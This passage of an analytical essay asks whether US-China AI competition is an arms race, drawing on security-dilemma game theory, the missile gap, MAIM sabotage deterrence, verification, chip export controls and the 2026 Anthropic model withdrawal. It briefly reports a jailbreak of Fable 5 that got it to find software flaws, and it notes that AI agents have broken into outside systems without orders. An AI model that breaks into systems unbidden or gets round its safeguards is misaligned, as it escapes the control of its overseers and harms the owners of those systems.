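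The added risk could be large. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years. If leaders have time to wait for proof, they might launch by mistake in one alarm out of 100, which gives about a 3 percent chance of accidental war over 30 years. If they have only minutes, they might launch in one alarm out of ten, and the chance rises to about 26 percent. Both countries would be in more danger even if the rival's AI were no better at finding submarines than before.

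In a crisis, each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. If Chinese leaders disperse their launchers because they expect an attack, American leaders may conclude that China is about to strike and that the launchers will soon be harder to find. Fearon considers an attack that starts this way more likely than a planned one in peacetime. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that an AI-planned strike with non-nuclear weapons could hit nuclear facilities and provoke nuclear retaliation.

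A state that expects to lose its deterrent could also try to hold back its rival's AI. Pimpale lists options from disrupting supplies and corrupting training data to physically attacking data centres, which would probably start a war. These options work only before the rival has trained the models that the state fears. The state could therefore be most tempted to attack years before AI can find any submarines.

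## When a military advantage produces a race

A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to speed up its own AI work or hold back its rival's. Most military advantages don't have this effect. British submarines carry enough nuclear missiles to devastate France, yet France has never tried to outbuild Britain. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more weapons. A new capability causes a race only if leaders fear the state that has it and expect to gain by hurrying.

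### A game between two states

Jervis used simple games to show how states that would both prefer peace can still end up arming against each other. Suppose two states must each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race. If both restrain, each gets 3, since they save money and take fewer risks. If both race, each gets 1. A state that restrains while its rival races gets 0. The best choice depends on what a state gets by racing alone.

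If a state gets 4 by racing alone, it should race whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The arms race argument is based on this prisoner's dilemma.

If racing alone pays only 2, a state does best by copying its rival. Jervis calls this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth

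2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1

so restraint is better whenever p is above 0.5. Two states with exactly the same interests may therefore race or not, depending on what each expects of the other.

The lead premise is about the payoff for racing alone, and the opacity premise is about how well each side can judge p. If a lead is worth 4, a state races even when it is certain that its rival will restrain, so better information about the rival's choice doesn't help. That information can prevent the race if a lead is worth only 2. People who want more transparency between the United States and China therefore assume, often without realising it, that being ahead is worth less than a stable peace.

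The stakes premise lowers the payoff for restraining alone. If a state that is left behind gets −3 instead of 0, and a state that races alone still gets 2, a state needs to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will restrain before it does the same. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited in this way the strongest force behind the security dilemma. He cites the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought falling behind would be a catastrophe.

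Transparency can help even when racing alone yields 4, if the contest lasts for years. Suppose it lasts ten years, and each state holds back until it catches the other racing. If both hold back throughout, each gets 3 a year, or 30 over the contest. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival notices, and 1 a year afterwards. Its total is 13 if the rival notices after one year, 25 after five years, and 34 after eight. So a state gains by cheating only if it can hide it for most of the contest.

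Fear of a rival's response no longer restrains cheating if a short lead is decisive, because the side that cheats wins before the other can respond. Jervis recommends splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats once. States can do this with missiles by removing a few at a time. This would be much harder with a technology they expected to produce a single winner.

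### Tools that serve both attack and defence

Jervis then found two main factors that make the dilemma better or worse. One is the offence-defence balance, and the other is whether a state's rivals can tell its defensive forces from offensive ones.

The balance between attack and defence affects how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose one state adds 100 units of arms. If defence costs less than attack, its rival might need only 50 units to feel as safe as before, the first state might answer with 25, and the additions would soon become negligible. If attack costs less, the rival might need 150 units and the first state 225, and at that rate the tenth addition would be more than 3,800. Only the second case produces a runaway race, even though the states have the same motives in both.

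| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look the same | Arms races are likely, and each side wants to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | States threaten each other somewhat, but both can be fairly safe. Most of history fits here. |
| They look different | Peaceful states can identify each other, but aggression may pay. An example would be missile submarines that are easy to find. | Peaceful states have little to fear. An example is missile submarines that nobody can find. |

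Mistaken beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually has it. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the side that attacked first to win quickly, so they hurried to mobilise, although trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed to man their own trenches instead of invading.

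Cyber operations are currently closest to the worst case, because attackers and defenders use the same models and attackers often act before system owners install fixes. An observer could not tell whether a model was being used for attack or defense by inspecting the building that houses it, or even the model's files, because its use depends on the user's instructions, which can change in minutes.

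That also removes a safeguard Jervis valued. He thought peaceful states would usually get a warning, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first, which takes time and is hard to hide. But a government that has spent years using AI to protect its networks already has most of what it needs to attack someone else's.

The other fields are more mixed. Replacing old ciphers is almost purely defensive, since it protects a state's messages without helping it read anyone else's. Image-recognition software is ambiguous, because a navy may use it to follow cargo ships or to look for missile launchers. Jervis points out that when peace depends on retaliation, missile defence over cities is an offensive weapon, because a state that has it could attack without fearing the response.

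For nuclear forces, however, the balance has favoured restraint, because a state can usually offset a rival's spending on a disarming attack by spending much less on hiding or protecting its own weapons.

### The missile gap

The United States raced against a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. American intelligence agencies had little information about how many missiles the Soviets were building, and in 1958 they thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

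President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the alarming estimates, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed little sign of a large force. But he could not publish the photographs because the flights were secret, and they did not settle the question because they covered only part of the country. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won the presidency. In August of that year, an American satellite had returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number may have been as low as four, while the United States had several dozen.

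The episode supports the opacity premise. The United States sped up its missile programmes because it feared the Soviet Union, which was in fact behind. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the country build a smaller arsenal.

But opacity cannot explain the whole build-up, because Kennedy continued it after the satellites had disproved the gap. Money, jobs and political promises can keep a race going after the original fear has gone. Kennedy's administration settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. The Air Force had wanted far more Minutemen, and a president who had promised to close the gap would have found it awkward to announce that there was none.

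Correcting the mistake also frightened the Soviet Union. In October 1961 an American official said in a speech that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev learned that his bluff had failed. A year later he tried to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

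AI could make it harder to correct a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead. Satellite photographs eventually showed that the Soviet Union did not have the missile lead Americans had feared, but they cannot show the capabilities of AI models that companies and intelligence agencies keep to themselves.

### Racing at the expense of safety

States can also race by taking more risks, without spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI.

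Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster.

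Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if none could do better by changing its own choice. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. When the maximum capability is 2, so that skill counts for more than taking risks, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
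|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less hostility makes everyone safer, and having more teams usually makes the contest more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowledge also raises the risk. Teams that know nothing about capabilities have no particular reason to fear a close finish, but a team that knows it is weak may cut safety to have a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from close contests. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, its safety level can be at most 0.3, because a more careful leader would lose to a rival that took no precautions. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

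But secrecy can also increase the risk of disaster. If the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams that know only their own capability have a 56 percent chance of disaster, compared with 42 percent if they know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

The missile gap is consistent with the model, even though better information might have slowed that race. The United States was far ahead in 1961, and in the model a leader that knows it has a large lead can be careful. Information is most dangerous in the model when it reveals a near tie. If Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, publishing exact comparisons might increase the pressure on both sides to be less careful.

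The model is too simple to show whether that would happen. It allows only one race with one winner and assumes the first AI is decisive, so the lead premise is built in. Every team is equally hostile to every other. Capability is fixed, so a team cannot catch up by spending more or stealing a rival's work, and the teams choose their safety levels once instead of reacting over time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest relaxing several of these assumptions. The model also leaves out the possibility that safer AI is more useful, although an army may get more from a targeting system that rarely makes mistakes than from a slightly faster one.

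Sarah Kreps takes a different view of speed in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. A faster and more open race could be more stable because it would shorten that period. Her argument is about miscalculation between governments, while the Oxford model is about accidents, and a policy that reduced one danger could easily increase the other.

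### Deterring a rival's AI project by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose stopping a race through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to lead Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance. It would start with covert interference and cyber attacks and, if those failed, move on to missile strikes on data centres. Expecting this, each state would give up trying to dominate the others.

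Sabotaging a rival's AI project has been compared to nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state using sabotage would act before its rival had finished. In the two-state game, sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. Suppose racing alone pays 4 if the project succeeds and 1 if a rival stops it, while mutual restraint pays 3. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint if sabotage works more than one time in three.

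The rival has to notice the project before it can sabotage it. If it has an even chance of noticing and then an even chance of stopping the project, sabotage works one time in four. Racing alone is then worth 3.25, which is still better than restraint.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains why states might fail to notice a rival's progress towards superintelligence. Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms or better use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors. American officials might also make the opposite mistake. They might see China stockpiling chips for ordinary cloud services, think it was a bid for superintelligence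 and attack. If each side expects such an attack, it has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States would spy on each other's projects and consider attacking them whether or not anyone had proposed a deterrence strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja also think a project would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give its rivals time to act. They are right that the dangers would exist anyway, but this doesn't show that encouraging states to prepare for sabotage would reduce them.

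Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves by small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, objects that a state could approach this point gradually and never take a step large enough to justify an attack. By the time the recursion was obvious, there might be little time left to stop it.

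Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyber attack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Small acts of sabotage could also show a rival that it was going too far. Their argument seems plausible for large attacks, which governments already expect to have serious consequences, but it is less convincing for software research, where a company might cross the threshold without anyone in its government realising.

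The threat may also be too weak to deter. A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it might have reached. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them without stopping either one. A state might also hide its programme, as Iraq did when it began a larger, secret effort to make material for nuclear weapons after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

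If sabotage proved too weak, states could turn to more violent attacks, but these might start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage secretly, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to agree on stages of escalation and to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that would alarm a rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

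According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), fortification would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage them. A government that can enter a network to watch a project can usually copy the model too, so the spying that is supposed to make deterrence work could help the weaker state catch up.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney reviews the debate and tries to estimate how likely the strategy is to work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage the American project enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would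 back down. Multiplying these gives the strategy about a 25 percent chance of working. The figures are his personal judgements, but they show how quickly confidence falls when a strategy depends on several uncertain steps.

Even if this kind of deterrence worked, it would not stop most of the competition described so far, which doesn't depend on superintelligence. A rule that allowed everything short of fully automated AI research would leave states free to race in all three fields.

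### Checking what the other side has

Verification addresses the cause of many of these problems. In the game where a state scores 2 by racing alone, an inspector who could assure each state that the other was restrained would end the race. Jervis says that inspections cannot guarantee a rival's future intentions but can give warning if it starts to cheat. Delaney thinks that without verification, states would feel pressure to break an agreement before their rivals did.

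Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking the location of AI chips and carrying out AI-assisted inspections of data centres. This could detect the training of the largest models, which requires huge numbers of chips. Suppose a country has 100 data centres and inspectors visit ten at random. If a forbidden training run uses 30 of the centres, the inspectors have about a 98 percent chance of visiting at least one. A small project in a single centre has a 90 percent chance of escaping a visit.

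Codebreaking and hacking can be small projects. The computing for each of Claude Mythos Preview's best-known attacks on ciphers cost about $100,000, or 0.001% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre. Inspectors who visited the right building might still see nothing unusual, because a model breaking a cipher uses the same chips as one writing business software. To tell the difference, they would have to read the model's instructions and results, which few governments would allow.

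A state cannot easily prove which exploits or code breaks it has. It can show a rival a missile without making the missile useless, but a rival that sees an exploit or a code break can repair the flaw or change ciphers. Proving that it has none is even harder, because an exploit may be a few pages of text that an official could keep on a memory stick. Seismographs can detect underground nuclear explosions and radars can follow missile tests, but a state can test an exploit out of sight on its own computers.

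Biological weapons show how badly an agreement can fail under these conditions. The treaty that bans them came into force in 1975 without an inspection system, partly because the same laboratories can make vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting all AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they describe a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on separate hardware, watermarks or safety procedures for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. If the plan worked, it would restore the distinction that Jervis valued so highly. It seems more promising for targeting systems, which armed forces install on a large scale, than for hacking tools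 that spy agencies don't want anyone to recognise.

Inspections could also reveal how close the race is, and in the Oxford model, states that learn they are nearly tied may take more risks. Inspectors might reduce this danger by reporting only whether a state has kept an agreed limit, not how far its research has advanced. The states would still have to trust the inspectors not to pass on anything else they saw.

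Where verification fails, a state can try to make a rival's lead less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, instead of relying on being first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience raises the payoff for restraining alone. If that payoff rose from 0 to 0.8, and the payoff for racing alone were 2, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than about 17 percent likely to restrain. Better network defences and well-hidden missiles could therefore make a race less likely even without inspections.

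## How governments have behaved

If military fears drive AI policy, governments should spend heavily on military AI, keep their best technology from rivals and refuse limits they cannot verify. The American government has done some of this, but not consistently. In June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two of the world's strongest AI models, six months after President Trump agreed to let China buy advanced AI chips. Outsiders know much less about what the Chinese government does, though its officials and military analysts have written a good deal about what they fear.

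### Military spending on AI

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks the United States and China are clearly not in an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI took up about 1 percent of the American defence budget. "That's not even a priority," he said. Bloomberg's reporters worked the figure out from budget documents because the Pentagon had no good number of its own.

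Scharre's standard comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace. As *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) explains, Wallace found that defence spending historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent in an arms race, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent. A budget that grows by 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years, while one that grows by 25 percent doubles in about three.

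Recent budget requests make the American case less clear. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 percent of its request. For fiscal 2027 Trump asked for about $1.5 trillion for defence, roughly 50 percent more than the year before. That increase is far above Wallace's threshold, but much of it is for ships, munitions and missile defence. The request includes more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, though most of that would buy aircraft and boats rather than AI. These are only requests, and Congress decides how much the Pentagon gets. China's official defence budget has lately grown by about 7 percent a year, though foreign analysts believe it leaves a lot out.

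The defence budget is also a poor measure of a race to develop AI, because private investors pay for most of the research. Scharre (2024) told a Senate committee that the Pentagon controlled 36 percent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and 3 percent by 2024. A government can therefore benefit from rapid progress in AI while spending little on it.

Scharre prefers to call the military contest an "adoption competition". He puts the gap between American and Chinese laboratories at 6 to 12 months, and thinks the American military is at least five years behind the laboratories. If American developers produced a model a year before their Chinese competitors, but the American military took five years to put it into service and the Chinese military took three, China would field it a year earlier. Scharre (2026) blamed slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military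 culture, not on ethical worries.

His argument fits targeting systems and drones better than hacking. Anthropic's engineers were reportedly adapting Mythos for the National Security Agency within months of its first release, and in his January memo Hegseth called for giving military users the newest models within 30 days of public release. A lead of a few months can matter if an agency adopts a model that quickly.

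### China's military purchases and its analysts' doubts

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from purchasing notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown University study of 343 AI contracts from 2020, estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military. A later Georgetown study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covered 2,857 contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and universities among the suppliers. Both studies cover only contracts that the military chose to publish, so the true total could be much higher.

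Chinese doctrine gives AI a central place. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as being on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese specialists have written openly about the obstacles to these aims. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, reviewed 59 articles from Chinese-language journals. The specialists who wrote them worried about poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust, and many thought China was behind the United States.

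Scharre heard similar doubts from serving and former Chinese officers. They wanted more AI but also wanted humans to supervise it, which Chinese speakers sometimes call having a human "above the loop". American officials, by contrast, often tell him that an authoritarian government will be keener to automate because it doesn't trust its people. Despite what the officers told him, Scharre worries that the Chinese military might take more risks because it feels behind, or because Xi has ordered it to field something quickly. That would be a race dynamic even if Chinese spending grew slowly.

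Chinese officials present China as the one being pushed into a race. In a 2021 position paper for a United Nations weapons conference, the government urged states not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI into a "grey rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He compared safety to brakes, without which a driver cannot confidently accelerate. Such statements are partly meant to embarrass Washington, and China kept buying military AI after making them. Chinese specialists wrote the journal articles mainly for each other, so the articles are better evidence of what those specialists believe.

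### Chip export controls

The clearest attempt to hold a rival back began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its reasons were mainly military. It said China used such chips to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make its military planning and decisions faster and more accurate. It also cited human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had come close to stating the lead premise as official policy when he said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

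American export controls on chips affect far more than the Chinese military, which could probably run its targeting software on a small fraction of the chips that Chinese companies want. American officials restricted the companies' supply because companies and the military use the same chips, and often the same models. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the chip bans. His remark suggests that the controls were working, at least for a time.

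Trump has treated the controls partly as something to trade. In May 2025 his administration said it would rescind a Biden rule that extended chip controls to most of the world, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which many electronics and weapons need, and suspended them after Trump met Xi. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

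A government convinced that a small lead in AI could decide a war would be very unlikely to sell part of that lead for a share of the revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that such sales help the United States by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument could hold in a long commercial contest, but it makes little sense if the race will end in a few years.

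### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified systems, and American forces used it to prepare the operation that removed Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*.

Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to attack targets without human control, and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do.

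On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally did so in early March. No American company had received this label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Hegseth had also threatened to use a Cold War production law to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

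The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces kept using Claude because they had no replacement ready. By then, OpenAI had announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. Anthropic sued, and on 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products.

The dispute shows how hard it is for one company to maintain limits when a competitor can take its place. Hegseth's demand also fits his memo telling commanders to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. But competition with China cannot be the whole explanation, because a government that cared most about its lead in AI would have been reluctant to ban one of its best suppliers over uses it said it did not plan.

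### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

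Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of 11 June. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software flaws. At least five other companies also raised concerns, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter forbidding the company to give any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access without a licence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

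Officials gave several reasons, all related to hacking. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The jailbreak had raised fears that outsiders could use Fable 5 to find unknown flaws and write exploits. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

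The evidence about the jailbreak was weak. Amazon's researchers had obtained exploit code for only one flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom the company showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 security specialists asked the government to lift the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Amodei for refusing to fix the jailbreak. Another official said that rival models did not need the same treatment because they were less capable than Mythos.

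The controls cut off allies as well as rivals. The European Union was offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that allies should have been using it to defend their networks at exactly that time. Even parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), while other American agencies, including the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's most advanced models.

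Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the "kill switch" showed that technological sovereignty "was never abstract". At a G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron tried to arrange access for trusted partners.

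On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. The company had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt reports of misuse. Lutnick kept the right to change his mind, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

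Lutnick had treated a model as a strategic good, like a missile part, which was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet did not count as exporting it. The department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

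The episode is good evidence that American officials believe the capability and stakes premises of the arms race argument when it comes to cyber operations. It is weaker evidence of a considered strategy, because they acted within a day, against one company, and reversed themselves in less than three weeks. Chatham House points out that blocking a finished model does not slow the development of the next one. Even a permanent ban would have delayed China only by months, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by about half a year.

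The ban may also have added competitors. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. European governments still wanted American help, and that same month several joined Pax Silica, an American-led scheme to secure AI supplies, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But the distrust lasted, and in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute its usual chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

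### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written summaries of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems.

Governments have put few other commitments on military AI in writing. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but Reuters reported that the United States and China declined. Relations between the two countries later improved, and after Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

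The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this commitment.

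Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would require little of either side. American officers already approve each strike, and Chinese officers told Scharre that they want supervision too. A commander could comply by looking at each target for 20 seconds, and no foreign inspector could tell whether the commander had looked carefully. Both governments have accepted only limits that require little of them, so the agreements are compatible with the opacity premise.

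The incident channel could be more useful because it doesn't depend on inspection. AI agents have already broken into outside systems without orders. If one entered a Chinese government network, American officials could quickly say it was an accident and help stop the agent, though Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, but they kept building missiles for decades.

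### Other reasons to go fast

Commercial competition explains the speed of AI development better than military fear does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell frontier models to businesses and consumers, and would compete for those customers even if China had no AI industry. In June 2026 the government was trying to slow releases that the companies wanted to make. Military motives better explain who may buy chips and use models, and how hard Hegseth pushed his commanders to adopt the models.

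Governments probably compete partly for prestige. Scharre compared the contest to the Space Race in an interview with the Carnegie Council, and China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot". But leaders would boast about being ahead whether they wanted prestige or feared an attack, so such remarks are weak evidence of why governments act.

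Agencies have interests of their own. A military service can use talk of an AI race to ask for more money, as the US Air Force used the missile gap, and an agency that controls access to models gains power over the companies that make them. Officials also cite new events to defend their side in old disputes. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown the company out of the Pentagon, although the administration said the two matters were unrelated. These interests don't always lead to faster adoption, since the bureaucracies that ask for AI money are also the ones Scharre blames for adopting it slowly.

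Companies also gain from describing AI as a race. RUSI notes that being named a trusted partner of the American government can be commercially valuable and can help a company win contracts. In 2025 OpenAI asked the government to protect AI developers' right to train on copyrighted material, and warned that the race would otherwise effectively be over. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Huang uses the same rivalry to argue for selling China more chips. They may all be sincere, but an official who accepts that the United States is in a race still has to decide which of them is right about how to win it.
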